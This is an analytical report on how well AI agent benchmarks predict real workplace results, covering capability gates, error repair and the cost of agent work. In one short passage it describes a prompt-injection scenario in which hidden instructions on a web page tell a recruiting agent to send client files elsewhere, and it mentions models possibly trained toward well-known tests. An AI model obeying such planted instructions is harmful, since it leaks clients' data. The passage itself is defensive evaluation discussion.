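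By November, the index had two new leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a wider gap on Epoch AI's own tasks, where human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have helped much.

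An employer who relied on the index would therefore have treated the two models as interchangeable when one was much more useful to Epoch AI. The size of the gap is uncertain because it is an average over so few tasks. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap is a little over twice that, so there is probably a real difference, but it could easily be half as large.

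No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test informative, but it also means the remaining tasks make agents look less useful than they are. The test also allows only one attempt, which is stricter than what most employees face. Ho mentions that he usually gets plenty of helpful comments on his drafts.

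### Time horizons and work inside AI companies

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, which should make it easier for an employer to use than an index score. Naam compares it with data OpenAI and Google have published about agents working on the companies' own research. OpenAI's data come from a post about research acceleration, and Google's come from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon.

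Naam estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on Epoch AI's index and divides it by the same model's horizon inside the company, both at an 80% success rate. The benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier as a whole on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

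The ratio roughly quadruples when Naam uses the frontier instead of the same model for comparison. The lower ratios are fairer because they don't attribute differences between companies' models to the benchmark. They still depend on converting the index to METR's scale, and small errors in that conversion matter because horizons grow so quickly from one model generation to the next.

Even if the ratio of 33 is correct, it would not mean that METR's test overstates a model's ability by a factor of 33. Real research includes tasks that nobody can do, such as getting a good result from an idea that doesn't work, and Naam lists this among the objections to his comparison. Impossible tasks have a large effect on the 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier worked example had a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and an 80% horizon of 65 minutes. If 15% of its tasks at work are impossible, it has to succeed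 at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which shortens its 80% horizon to 16 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, because no agent could succeed at 80% of the tasks.

The human times may also differ. METR times people who are new to a project, so the same work counts as a shorter task if a company uses times from its own researchers, who already know the project.

According to The Rundown AI's summary of an OpenAI report on its research, more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention. Agents in METR's test get no such help, so counting only unaided successes would lower OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's success charts also exclude uncertain outcomes, and excluding them could have raised or lowered the results.

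Naam's claim about growth may be more important than his ratios. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference in how people measure time, would shorten every horizon by about the same factor and not change the growth rate, so neither could explain a real difference in growth. Benchmark progress may not carry over to real research, or researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if benchmark progress carried over perfectly. Four months of data are not enough to show whether the growth rates really differ, or why.

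Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Ho cites a METR finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, although they grow at about the same rate. If the factor is 100, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. Naam's ratios are of a similar size, so they would not be unusual for a difference between two kinds of task.

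Some kinds of work may not have a horizon. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at Remote Labor Index projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. A recruiter therefore can't assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon in software can do a 20-minute reference check.

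### Workflow tests disagree with one another

An employer who looked only at workflow tests would also find a wide range of scores. When Brand and Burnham reviewed three such tests in February 2026, the top scores were about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The later scores for the first two tests in the table come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of current leaderboards.

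| Test | Top score, February 2026 | Latest top score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 74% | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Mercor ran it, on 213 public tasks |
| APEX-Agents | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Half as many tasks, clearer wording, new tools and judge |
| Remote Labor Index | About 4% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) | More time, software and money, and a critic |

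Different pass marks partly explain the spread in the February scores. On GDPval, an expert has to judge the agent's work at least as good as one professional's, while on APEX-Agents the work has to meet every criterion in the rubric. GDPval also provides only relevant files. Remote Labor Index tasks require animations, 3D models and other products that are hard for agents to make and easy for graders to reject. Task length doesn't explain the spread, because the top score on GDPval was more than twice that on APEX-Agents even though GDPval tasks take people much longer.

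Because the tests changed, the table can't show how fast agents improved. The 88.3% for GDPval doesn't continue OpenAI's own series, and the clearer tasks in the revised APEX-Agents would have raised scores even if the agents had not improved. Some of the progress is certainly real, since the best score on the revised APEX-Agents has risen almost 16 points from the 68.6% it stood at when Mercor introduced the revision in September.

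Two tests that cover the same profession can also give very different scores. Harvey LAB consists of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys and graded on finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score on it, 27.4%, but scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is corporate law.

Model rankings also differ between tests. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, which includes chip design and quantitative trading, although they call it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 was well ahead on Epoch AI's tasks, which include building data tools. Both results can be right because the tests sample different work.

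In May 2025, xbench ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in recruitment. This result is weaker evidence because Flash was also the judge, and a gap of about three points on 50 tasks could be chance.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers want

Software is the best field in which to look for a link between the two kinds of score, because it has had both for years. On Mercor's leaderboards, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified but only 54.6% on FrontierCode, where that is the top score. Maintainers built FrontierCode's 150 tasks, and each fix is graded on whether the project would merge it, given its correctness, tests, scope and fit with the project's conventions.

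Some of this 44-point difference probably comes from harder problems and from different effort settings, since Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort on SWE-bench Verified but medium effort on FrontierCode. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass is cleaner evidence, because the code stayed the same and only the grader changed. The share rejected may be lower with newer models, but a fix can pass without meeting much of what maintainers care about.

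A high score can also hide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are almost tied on SWE-bench Verified, at 96.7% and 96.6%, but on sudo L7, a coding test listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* site, they score 50.6% and 32.2%. Sudo L7's 60 tasks require agents to choose architectures, spot hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should not ship. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are already close to the maximum, so it could hardly have shown a gap this large even if it tested the same skills.

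### Why the scores come apart

Developers may train models towards well-known tests, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a school student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Mercor provides some evidence of this by writing new questions in the style of existing tests. On BrowseComp's public questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 95.4% and Sonnet 5.5 scores 86.6%. On Mercor's new questions, both score lower and Sonnet 5.5 leads by 73.0% to 67.7%.

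On SWE-bench Verified, Fable 5 drops from 95.9% to 78.7% on the new tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stays at about 83% and GPT-5.6 Terra at about 78%. If the new tasks were simply harder, all three scores would tend to fall. The pattern suggests that some of Fable 5's original lead was specific to the old tasks, though with only 50 new ones, a few tasks could account for several points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models for which Mercor lists both scores do better on the new questions, so question writers can't guarantee that a new set is as hard as the old one.

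Workflow tests have the same weakness. Mercor sells more than 50,000 training tasks from the same network of experts that builds its tests. Training on similar tasks is legitimate, since trainee bankers also learn from old deals, but it could raise an agent's APEX-Agents score more than it improves the agent's work at a bank.

A weak harness explains some of the low scores. The Remote Labor Index originally gave agents one hour and little relevant software, and Ho's agents had trouble copying text between browser tabs. Better software can fix such problems without making the model more capable. But better software would not have fixed GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, because the agent had what it needed to run the experiment but set the limit too low.

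Missing context is only part of the explanation. In the revised APEX-Agents, Bennett and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored 29.7% higher on tasks where it searched the project's emails and other communications, but it rarely searched them even though they were available. Epoch AI gave its agents about as much context as a new employee would have, and they still fell short. A new employee would also ask questions and gradually learn what colleagues expect, which an agent with one attempt and no human help can't do. Ho did give Claude feedback, which removed some errors from its article but introduced others.

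A better-supported explanation is that the test doesn't score some aspects of quality, since METR's maintainers found many problems in code that had already passed. The same applies outside software, where a program can confirm that a chart contains the right numbers but not that readers can see its point at a glance.

The other well-supported explanation is judgement, which matters most when nobody has specified the problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training technique to match a recent one devised by people. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. They had to decide which ideas were worth testing, and recent models are much better at carrying out a well-defined experiment than at choosing one. This early result used only one human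 technique for comparison, so the 15% figure may not hold for others.

Work that software can mark is the easiest both to train agents on and to test. This probably explains both why agents have poor judgement and why tests leave some aspects of quality unscored. If so, a recruiter would see an agent become excellent at searching long before it got better at deciding whom to call.

### What the scores still predict

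Capability scores still have some value as predictors of professional work. Bennett and colleagues report that APEX-Agents ranks models in much the same order as other tests do, with a few exceptions. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen from 1.25% for Gemini 3 Pro to 15.8% for Fable 5, and newer models that beat their predecessors there generally beat them on capability tests too. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's October test, and they also trail the best closed models on many capability tests. Brand and Burnham are right to expect better scores to come with more useful agents.

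That is compatible with the 17-point gap between two models that tied on the index, because a score that predicts work well across a wide range of ability can predict it badly among agents of similar ability. Suppose an agent's work score depends on its general ability plus other influences, such as how it handles vague instructions, which have a standard deviation of five points. Among agents of all generations, general ability might have a standard deviation of ten points, and the correlation between ability and work score is then 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. Among the few leading models, ability might have a standard deviation of only two points. The other influences still vary as much as before, so the correlation falls to 0.37.

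A recruitment firm can safely rely on capability scores to choose between this year's best model and one from two years ago. The scores are much less useful for choosing between the two current leaders, which is the decision most buyers face.

Even with a perfect correlation, the firm would know only how the agents rank, not whether the best one is good enough. An agent that scores 95% on search might produce shortlists that a client would accept nine times in ten, or one time in ten, and the firm would have to grade some shortlists to find out which. Epoch AI learned by looking at the charts that it could hand over chart-making. Fable 5.1's index score of 166 could not have shown this, because the same score applied to the research reports, which still needed a person.

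## Should capability tests gate workflow tests?

Under a capability gate, evaluators build, run or trust a workflow test only after a capability score passes a threshold. Capability scores can separate a strong agent from a clearly weaker one, so a gate may save some work. For example, a recruitment firm could skip the expense of grading an agent's shortlists if the agent is poor at web search.

### The rule behind xbench

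HSG has such a rule for xbench. It uses capability tests to detect breakthroughs in single abilities, and when an ability reaches the required level, "that's when it's ready to move into Profession-Aligned evaluation". For example, HSG saw agents improving quickly at search on DeepSearch, which made it seem feasible for them to screen CVs, judge how well candidates fit a vacancy and find influencers for a campaign. HSG says this is why it launched the recruitment and marketing tests.

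HSG doesn't specify the score that agents had to reach. It describes a trend in DeepSearch results, so another tester with the same results couldn't tell whether search had passed.

The dates also suggest that the rule is fairly loose. TMTPost's *Sequoia China Launches xBench, a New AI Benchmarking Tool* (2025) reported the launch on 26 May, and HSG lists all four tests, two of each kind, in that first release. HSG had been testing models privately for more than two years, so it may well have watched search improve before it started on recruitment. But outsiders could not have seen models pass a search test before the next test was introduced. Chen and colleagues also had other reasons for choosing the two fields, including their market size and the historical business data that partner firms could supply.

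The rule affects what HSG tests next. HSG plans to expand its professional tests as agents make breakthroughs in long-term memory, negotiation and discovering problems. Until then, xbench will not measure how badly agents perform at tasks such as negotiating a salary.

### Building, running and believing

A capability test can gate the decision to build a workflow test, to run it on a particular agent, or to believe and act on the result. HSG's rule is mainly about building the test. People who argue about gates often have different decisions in mind, and a gate that makes sense for one decision can be a mistake for another.

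Whether to build a test depends on the best agent that will exist when the test is ready, because the same test will be used for every agent. If a test takes six months to build and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of the tasks that agents can complete will more than triple before the test is ready. A tester who starts building only once agents are good enough will therefore finish too late to observe them reaching that point.

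The decision to run an existing test depends on one agent and the cost of grading its work. Wrongly skipping an agent affects only that agent, and the tester can correct the mistake the following week.

A firm decides whether to believe a result after the agent has done the work. Suppose an agent fails a search test but produces 20 shortlists that experienced headhunters would send to a client. The firm shouldn't discard the shortlists because of the search score, which was only a way to predict their quality. The firm can now judge that quality directly.

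The exception is dangers that the workflow test is unlikely to contain. A candidate's web page might include hidden instructions to send the client's files somewhere else. If none of the pages the agent visited had such instructions, twenty good shortlists are no evidence of how it would respond to them. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating how mature an agent is, has a safety gate for this reason. An agent that falls short on any one of several abilities, such as keeping outside text separate from its instructions or protecting passwords, stays at the lowest rating however well it scores elsewhere. In the headline rating, an ability that nobody has assessed counts as a failed one.

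This kind of gate is easier to defend than a gate on search. Good shortlists can outweigh a poor search score because they are better evidence about the same thing, but they don't make up for a tendency to leak files.

### What a gate saves

The main reason to require agents to pass capability tests before running workflow tests is to save grading time. Grading one model's work on GDPval took roughly a year of one person's time, whereas a judge model can mark short search answers almost at once. Capability tests can screen out agents that can't open the files before anyone spends time grading their work.

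A gate would have helped in *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), which tested nine models on 12 kinds of investment-management task, with a limit of 12 turns per task. Microsoft's Phi-4 ran out of turns in all 1,980 of its runs and scored zero throughout. Ten runs would have revealed the problem. The waste was small because software did the grading, but it would have been expensive if experts had done it.

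Testers also learn little from scores near zero, partly because such scores don't show whether the agent or the test is at fault. This happened with *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test from the software company Postman in which agents do jobs by sending requests to other programs, either one subtask at a time or in chains of up to 20. Of the 226 chains, all 19 models failed 18 in every attempt. A reference solution passed each of the 18, so they were possible, but the grader also checked intermediate steps that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Wan and colleagues leave open whether these chains were too hard or the instructions left out too much. A rare success wouldn't settle this either. On another chain that fits the same pattern, the models succeeded once in 95 attempts.

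Gating is also supposed to make failures easier to diagnose. A bad shortlist can result from poor searching, a misread vacancy, or confusion between two people with the same name. If the agent has already passed a search test, poor searching is less likely and the firm can check the other causes. That is a good reason to run a search test, but not to withhold the workflow test from agents that fail it, because the firm would benefit just as much from running the search test after a bad shortlist.

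### Twenty steps in a row

The more theoretical argument for gating is that the success rates of individual steps multiply. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step's outcome is independent of the others. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole job with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, this rises to 82%, but it falls below half if the job has 69 or more steps.

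One weak ability can make an agent fail a whole job. If a job requires 20 steps and an agent succeeds 99% of the time at 19 of them but only half the time at the other, it completes the job 41% of the time. Making it perfect at the 19 steps would raise this only to 50%. If the weak step is search, a search test would expose the problem before anyone paid to grade a shortlist.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that a failed step stays failed. Wan and colleagues tested the same subtasks singly and in chains, so they could check the result. They multiplied each model's success rates on single subtasks to predict how it would do on chains of 20. Excluding the groups of chains that no model could complete at that length, the average prediction was 41.4%, but the models actually completed 74.4%.

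Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap, but don't say how much each contributes. First, the grading checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so an agent can pass without getting everything right. Second, a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a chain usually succeeds at the later ones too. For an employer, though, the grading may be fairly realistic, since a client who receives a good shortlist doesn't mind if the agent made a mistake along the way.

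A gate set by multiplying single-step success rates would therefore be much too high. If failures were independent, an agent would need to succeed at 98.2% of single steps to complete 70% of 20-step jobs. The best of the 19 models managed 96.5%, so the gate would have rejected all of them, even though on average they completed more than 70% of the chains.

Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing, editing documents and moving between applications. The agents repaired 725 of them without help. On desktop tasks they repaired 54.8%, typically within two steps. If an agent makes errors at 5% of its steps and repairs 54.8% of them, about 2.3% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 63%.

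The repair rate depends on the model. On the same desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. On web tasks the rate was 32.8%, but those runs used a different model and harness and had no screenshots, so the difference may have little to do with the type of task.

Repairing some errors didn't help much if others remained. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those on which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference, because agents are more likely both to repair their errors and to finish when a task is easy. Still, the figures fit the idea that one unrepaired error can spoil a job.

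Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a less encouraging picture of repair in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had a language model analyse 95 failed runs in detail. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In an example they take from earlier work, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

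These results are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues, because Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at failures, which excluded runs in which an agent repaired its error and succeeded. Together, the two sets of results suggest that agents repair many errors quickly and tend to overlook the rest. The multiplication therefore gives too low a success rate for the average job, but it correctly reflects that a single overlooked error can make a job fail.

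### A gate as a screen

Using a capability test to decide whether to run a workflow test is like medical screening, where a cheap test determines who gets an expensive one. To illustrate the gains and losses with invented numbers, suppose a company is considering 100 pairs, each consisting of one agent and one workflow. In 20 of the pairs, the agent does the work well enough to be useful, but the company doesn't know which 20.

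If the gate passes 90% of the workable pairs and 30% of the rest, it passes 18 of the 20 workable pairs and 24 of the other 80. The company then runs 42 workflow tests instead of 100, but never learns that two of the pairs it rejected were workable. Of the pairs that pass, 43% are workable, compared with 20% of the original 100.

A weaker predictor might pass 70% of the workable pairs and 50% of the rest. The company would run 54 workflow tests and screen out six workable pairs, and only 26% of the pairs that passed would be workable.

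Whether the gate's savings justify losing workable pairs depends on prices. Suppose each workflow test costs $5,000 and each capability test costs $200. The last column of the table shows the money saved per workable pair lost. If a workable pair is worth more than that, the company would do better without the gate.

| Situation | Workflow tests to run | Workable pairs lost | Saving per workable pair lost |
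|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, 20 workable pairs | 100 | 0 | – |
| Good predictor, 20 workable pairs | 42 | 2 | $135,000 |
| Weaker predictor, 20 workable pairs | 54 | 6 | $35,000 |
| Good predictor, 60 workable pairs | 66 | 6 | $25,000 |

The weaker gate saves almost as much money in total as the good one, $210,000 compared with $270,000, but loses three times as many workable pairs. An agent that took over much of a junior researcher's desk work could easily be worth more than $35,000 to a recruitment firm, so the firm might want the good gate but not the weaker one.

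The last row shows the effect of better agents. If 60 of the 100 pairs are workable, the same good predictor wrongly screens out six of them and saves fewer tests. So gates are most useful when few pairs are workable, and a gate that made sense in 2025 may not be worth using a year later, even if it predicts as well as before. It may also predict less well by then, because capability scores are worse at separating agents of similar ability.

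This calculation depends most on the 90% and 30%, and HSG has not published such figures for search and recruitment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises anyone who relies on a benchmark to check that it correlates with success in real use, for example that an agent's score on frequently asked customer questions predicts customer satisfaction.

To learn how many workable pairs the gate rejects, someone has to run the workflow test on rejected pairs. A company that never does this sees workflow results only for the pairs that passed, so it can't tell the good gate from the weaker one.

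It could instead test a random sample of the rejects. In the example, the good gate rejects 58 pairs, two of which are workable, while the weaker gate rejects 46, six of which are workable. A sample of ten rejects would include at least one workable pair 32% of the time with the good gate and 79% of the time with the weaker one. Finding one workable pair wouldn't prove that the gate is bad, but finding several would be a good reason to lower it or drop it.

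Testers can also improve how well a capability test predicts workflow results. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that a high score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to succeed. A search test that an agent can partly pass from memory would be a poor gate for a recruitment workflow test, because the agent is unlikely to have memorised this month's candidates.

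Repeated trials also make a test more useful as a gate. When Wan and colleagues counted a task as passed if a model succeeded in any of five attempts, the 19 models scored between 85.4% and 92.3%. When they required success in all five, the scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The wider spread makes it easier for a gate to separate agents, though it doesn't guarantee better prediction. Consistency also matters in itself to a firm that can't ask its clients to choose among several shortlists.

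Adding a gate for each ability that the job requires can reject many workable pairs. If nine gates each pass 90% of workable pairs and their mistakes are independent, only 39% pass all nine. If the gates make the same mistakes, far fewer workable pairs are lost, but the extra gates add little information.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, found the second pattern at a global bank. A panel watched demonstrations of ten agent platforms and rated each on nine abilities, such as memory, planning and tool use. Eight of the nine ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an impressive demonstration raises every rating, and estimate that the panel measured about one and a half separate things instead of nine. Passing nine gates based on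 those ratings would therefore be closer to passing one. Ali and colleagues recommend requesting separate evidence of each ability, such as records of actual runs.

### Abilities out of order

A gate also assumes that an agent must have the simpler ability before it can do the larger job. HSG warns that abilities don't always arrive in order, and *EVM-QuestBench* (2026) provides evidence of this in one narrow field, writing code for blockchain transactions. It tests models on single operations and on jobs that combine several. Claude Haiku 4.5 did reasonably well on single operations but passed only 13 of the 45 combined jobs, while the top models passed 33 to 41. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were weaker on single operations but did well on the combined jobs. A gate based on single operations would have favoured the wrong models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) likewise concludes from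 its review of research on agents' failures that agents competent at the parts of a task don't reliably succeed at the whole.

Nor does skill in one field guarantee skill in another. DeepSeek R1 was excellent at mathematics and coding, according to Chen and colleagues, but came eighth of ten in recruitment. A search gate would probably have done better here, since they put R1's result down to its not being adapted for search. But even a search gate gives an agent one score for every job that involves searching. Grok3-Search came third of nine in marketing and ninth of ten in recruitment. No single threshold on a search test could have passed it for the first job and rejected it for the second. (With 50 tasks in each test, some of that difference may be chance.)

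### Weak models with good tools

A gate usually tests the model in a standard harness, while an employer can give it better tools. *Knowledge or Calculator?* measured how much difference this makes by giving models written procedures and tested programs for the financial calculations. Without either, GPT-4.1 scored 0.330 out of 1, below GPT-5.4 (0.430) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.534). With both, it scored 0.735, the highest of the nine models, but a gate requiring an unaided score of 0.4 would have excluded it.

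Its first place shouldn't be taken literally, because a technical fault had held back GPT-5.4. Once that fault and some scoring problems are corrected, GPT-5.4's score rises from 0.520 to 0.680 and the top six models are within 0.10 of one another. The result still counts against using capability tests as a gate, since a model that looked clearly weaker without the tools had caught up with the rest.

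On their own, the programs raised the average score of the eight models other than Phi-4 by 19.5 points, compared with 5.6 points for the written procedures. For stress testing, where the agent calculates how a portfolio would do in a crisis, the average rose from 0.017 to 0.469. A gate on financial arithmetic would have tested an ability that the agent no longer needed once it had programs to do the calculations.

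A gate can also reject a strong agent because of the harness used to test it, as it would have done with GLM-5.1. With the full set of aids, GLM-5.1 scored 0.285 in the main harness, where 37.9% of its tool calls were malformed. It scored 0.779, the second-highest result, in a different harness with the same procedures, tools and turn limit.

Builders can go further and design the whole agent around an unreliable model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports success on a task of that length by dividing it into very small steps and correcting errors along the way. Few jobs divide so neatly, but for those that do, the model's performance on long tasks is the wrong thing to test, because the model does only small steps in the finished agent.

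### Abilities nobody listed

Testers can gate only on abilities they have thought of, and workflow tests sometimes reveal others. In a trial in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, GPT-4.1 managed an investment portfolio through nine stages, from reading the client's mandate to rebalancing the holdings. The mandate sets limits, such as the share of the money that can go into one sector. All 33 portfolios met the mandate when each stage received correct inputs, but none did when each stage used the agent's own earlier output.

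At the first stage, the agent had rewritten the mandate in a plausible but non-standard form. The software that built the portfolio couldn't find several of the limits and silently dropped them. The later stages for monitoring, stress-testing and finding risks each checked the portfolio against the incomplete mandate, found nothing wrong and scored a perfect 1.000.

The trial shows that an agent can pass a test at almost every stage and still fail the client every time. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, because it covered one model with one mandate, and part of the trouble came from software that couldn't handle some of the limits. An agent could easily fail the same way in recruitment. If it drops the condition that a general manager must have run a company with its own research in China, and then checks every candidate against the remaining conditions, all of its checks will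 pass even if no candidate meets the dropped one.

After such a failure, a tester can add a capability test for copying a client's conditions accurately. That test would have been hard to think of beforehand, and existing benchmarks wouldn't have filled the gap. The two skills they test most, getting information and working with computers, account for less than 5% of American employment when Wang and colleagues weight skills by their importance in each job.

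HSG's approach is less strict than its progression rule suggests. It starts from what businesses need and defines professional tasks "even in cases where no fully formed product exists yet". Chen and colleagues also keep a category for work that a tester could score but that AI can't yet do. If HSG wrote tests for that category, it would be building workflow tests before AI had the necessary abilities, contrary to the progression rule. For valuable work, writing tests in advance seems the better policy, since a tester who runs them only occasionally loses little from early scores of zero.

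### Alternatives to a gate

Testers can run both kinds of test in parallel. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar approach in OpenAI's checks for dangerous capabilities, which combine a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent new models and slower "deep dives" led by experts. The deep dives don't have to wait for an automated score to reach a threshold. Running both kinds of test costs more, but it produces pairs of scores for the same agents, including agents that a gate would have excluded. A company needs those pairs to find out whether a gate would work.

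A company with one job in mind could instead start with the workflow test and use capability tests to explain failures. If a recruiting agent's shortlists leave out obvious candidates, the company can give the agent a search test. If the agent passes, the company can check how it interpreted the vacancy. The company then pays only for capability tests that relate to a problem it has seen.

However, evaluators should read the record of a failed run before running any capability test, because the cause may not be a missing ability. In one group of 58 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, a fault that a search or reasoning test would not have found.

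The record can also show that an agent came closer to succeeding than its score suggests. On Wan and colleagues' longest chains, again excluding those that no model could complete, the agent had done all the required work correctly in 77% of failures and got only the final answer wrong. Nearly all of these cases came from two groups of tasks, so the figure probably doesn't apply to agents in general. But a developer who knew only that the agent had failed might have worked on improving the wrong ability.

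A company that could use an AI system for many jobs has to decide where to start. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) propose ranking the jobs. They estimated an AI system's level on 18 general abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's intentions, and asked 410 employees how important each ability is to their work. They combined the two into a score for how well the system suits each kind of work. The score doesn't show whether the system is good enough at any of that work, and Prunty and colleagues say it can't replace a pilot. They compare it to an aptitude test that helps an employer shortlist applicants who will still have a probation period. Ranking avoids the worst feature of a gate, because a low score moves a job down the list without ruling it out.

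The other option is a small pilot, in which every agent attempts a few tasks from the workflow itself. For the same 100 pairs, a full workflow test might have 50 tasks at $100 each, and the agent might succeed at 80% of the tasks in a workable pair and 30% in the others. The company gives each pair five tasks and continues with those that succeed at three or more. On average, about 19 of the 20 workable pairs and 13 of the other 80 will pass. The pilot and the remaining tasks for those 32 pairs cost about $194,000, compared with $230,000 for the good gate, and the company loses one workable pair instead of two.

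The pilot does well because success on a few tasks from a job usually predicts success on the rest better than a score on a different test does. Five tasks can separate a good agent from a bad one, but not from one that is nearly good enough. If the agents in the unworkable pairs succeed at 60% of tasks instead of 30%, about 55 of the 80 pairs will pass. Writing and grading the tasks also takes work, so a quick check that the agent can open files and finish within its turn limit should still come first.

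A recruitment firm already has suitable tasks in its records. It can take five recent vacancies, give each agent the client's original request and ask one of its headhunters to judge the shortlists. The agents probably won't come across a web page with hidden instructions during those five tasks, so the firm should test for that separately before it gives any agent access to its clients' files.

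## What score is good enough: cost, checking and market acceptance

Suppose a headhunter would send three of an agent's five trial shortlists to a client. Whether that score is good enough depends on what the firm now pays for a shortlist, what it costs to run the agent and check its work, and what happens when a bad shortlist reaches the client.

### Technology-market fit

xbench's answer is technology-market fit, or TMF, the point at which an agent's quality and cost are acceptable to those who now pay people for the work. To find it, Chen and colleagues start by pricing each task. They record how long a human expert takes and estimate the task's value from what such an expert earns. Patwardhan and colleagues price GDPval's tasks in much the same way, by multiplying the expert's time by the median wage in the occupation. The mean price of their public tasks is $398, but the median is only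 $175, because a few very long tasks raise the average.

This price is roughly the most a buyer would pay for an agent's work of the same quality, since the buyer could hire a person instead. The value of the work can differ from this price. For example, a good shortlist can earn a recruitment firm a fee much larger than the headhunter's pay for the hours spent on it. Pricing by human time also leaves out work that nobody buys today because people charge too much for it.

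Chen and colleagues propose a chart with score on the vertical axis and cost on the horizontal one. One curve marks the lowest score that buyers accept at each cost. Buyers also accept anything above and to the left of this curve, because those results are better or cheaper. Another curve marks the best score that any agent can deliver at each cost. It usually rises, because reasoning for longer or making more attempts tends to improve the score but costs more. Agents can deliver anything below and to the right of this curve. If the two regions overlap, an agent can deliver a result that a buyer would accept.

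With invented prices, three points on such a chart might look like this.

| Score | Most a buyer would pay | Least an agent would cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $5 | $2 |
| 80 | $20 | $15 |
| 95 | $38 | $90 |

The agent has a market at scores of 60 and 80, while people keep the work that has to be nearly perfect. At a score of 80, the gap between the two prices leaves $5 per task for the buyer and the seller to share. A gap like this is easier to interpret than the area of the overlap, which Chen and colleagues say represents the value an agent generates per task. That can't be quite right, because an area on this chart is measured in points multiplied by dollars.

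Chen and colleagues expect every profession to go through three stages. In the first, before TMF, the regions don't overlap and agents have little effect on anyone's work. In the second, the regions overlap, and agents take over repetitive tasks and work of moderate quality for less than the lowest human price, while people still do the difficult work. In the third, experts move from doing the work to building tests and training for specialised agents, and sell those agents' services. HSG expects better technology, with more computing power and data, to bring a profession into the second stage, and the profession's own experts to bring it into the third. A chart of score against cost can show that the second stage has begun, but not the third, which depends on how experts choose to organise their work.

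Chen and colleagues were still planning the curves when they published their first results. Those results rank agents by score alone, so they don't show whether OpenAI's o3, which led in recruitment with 78.5 out of 100, had reached TMF.

### After an agent meets the target

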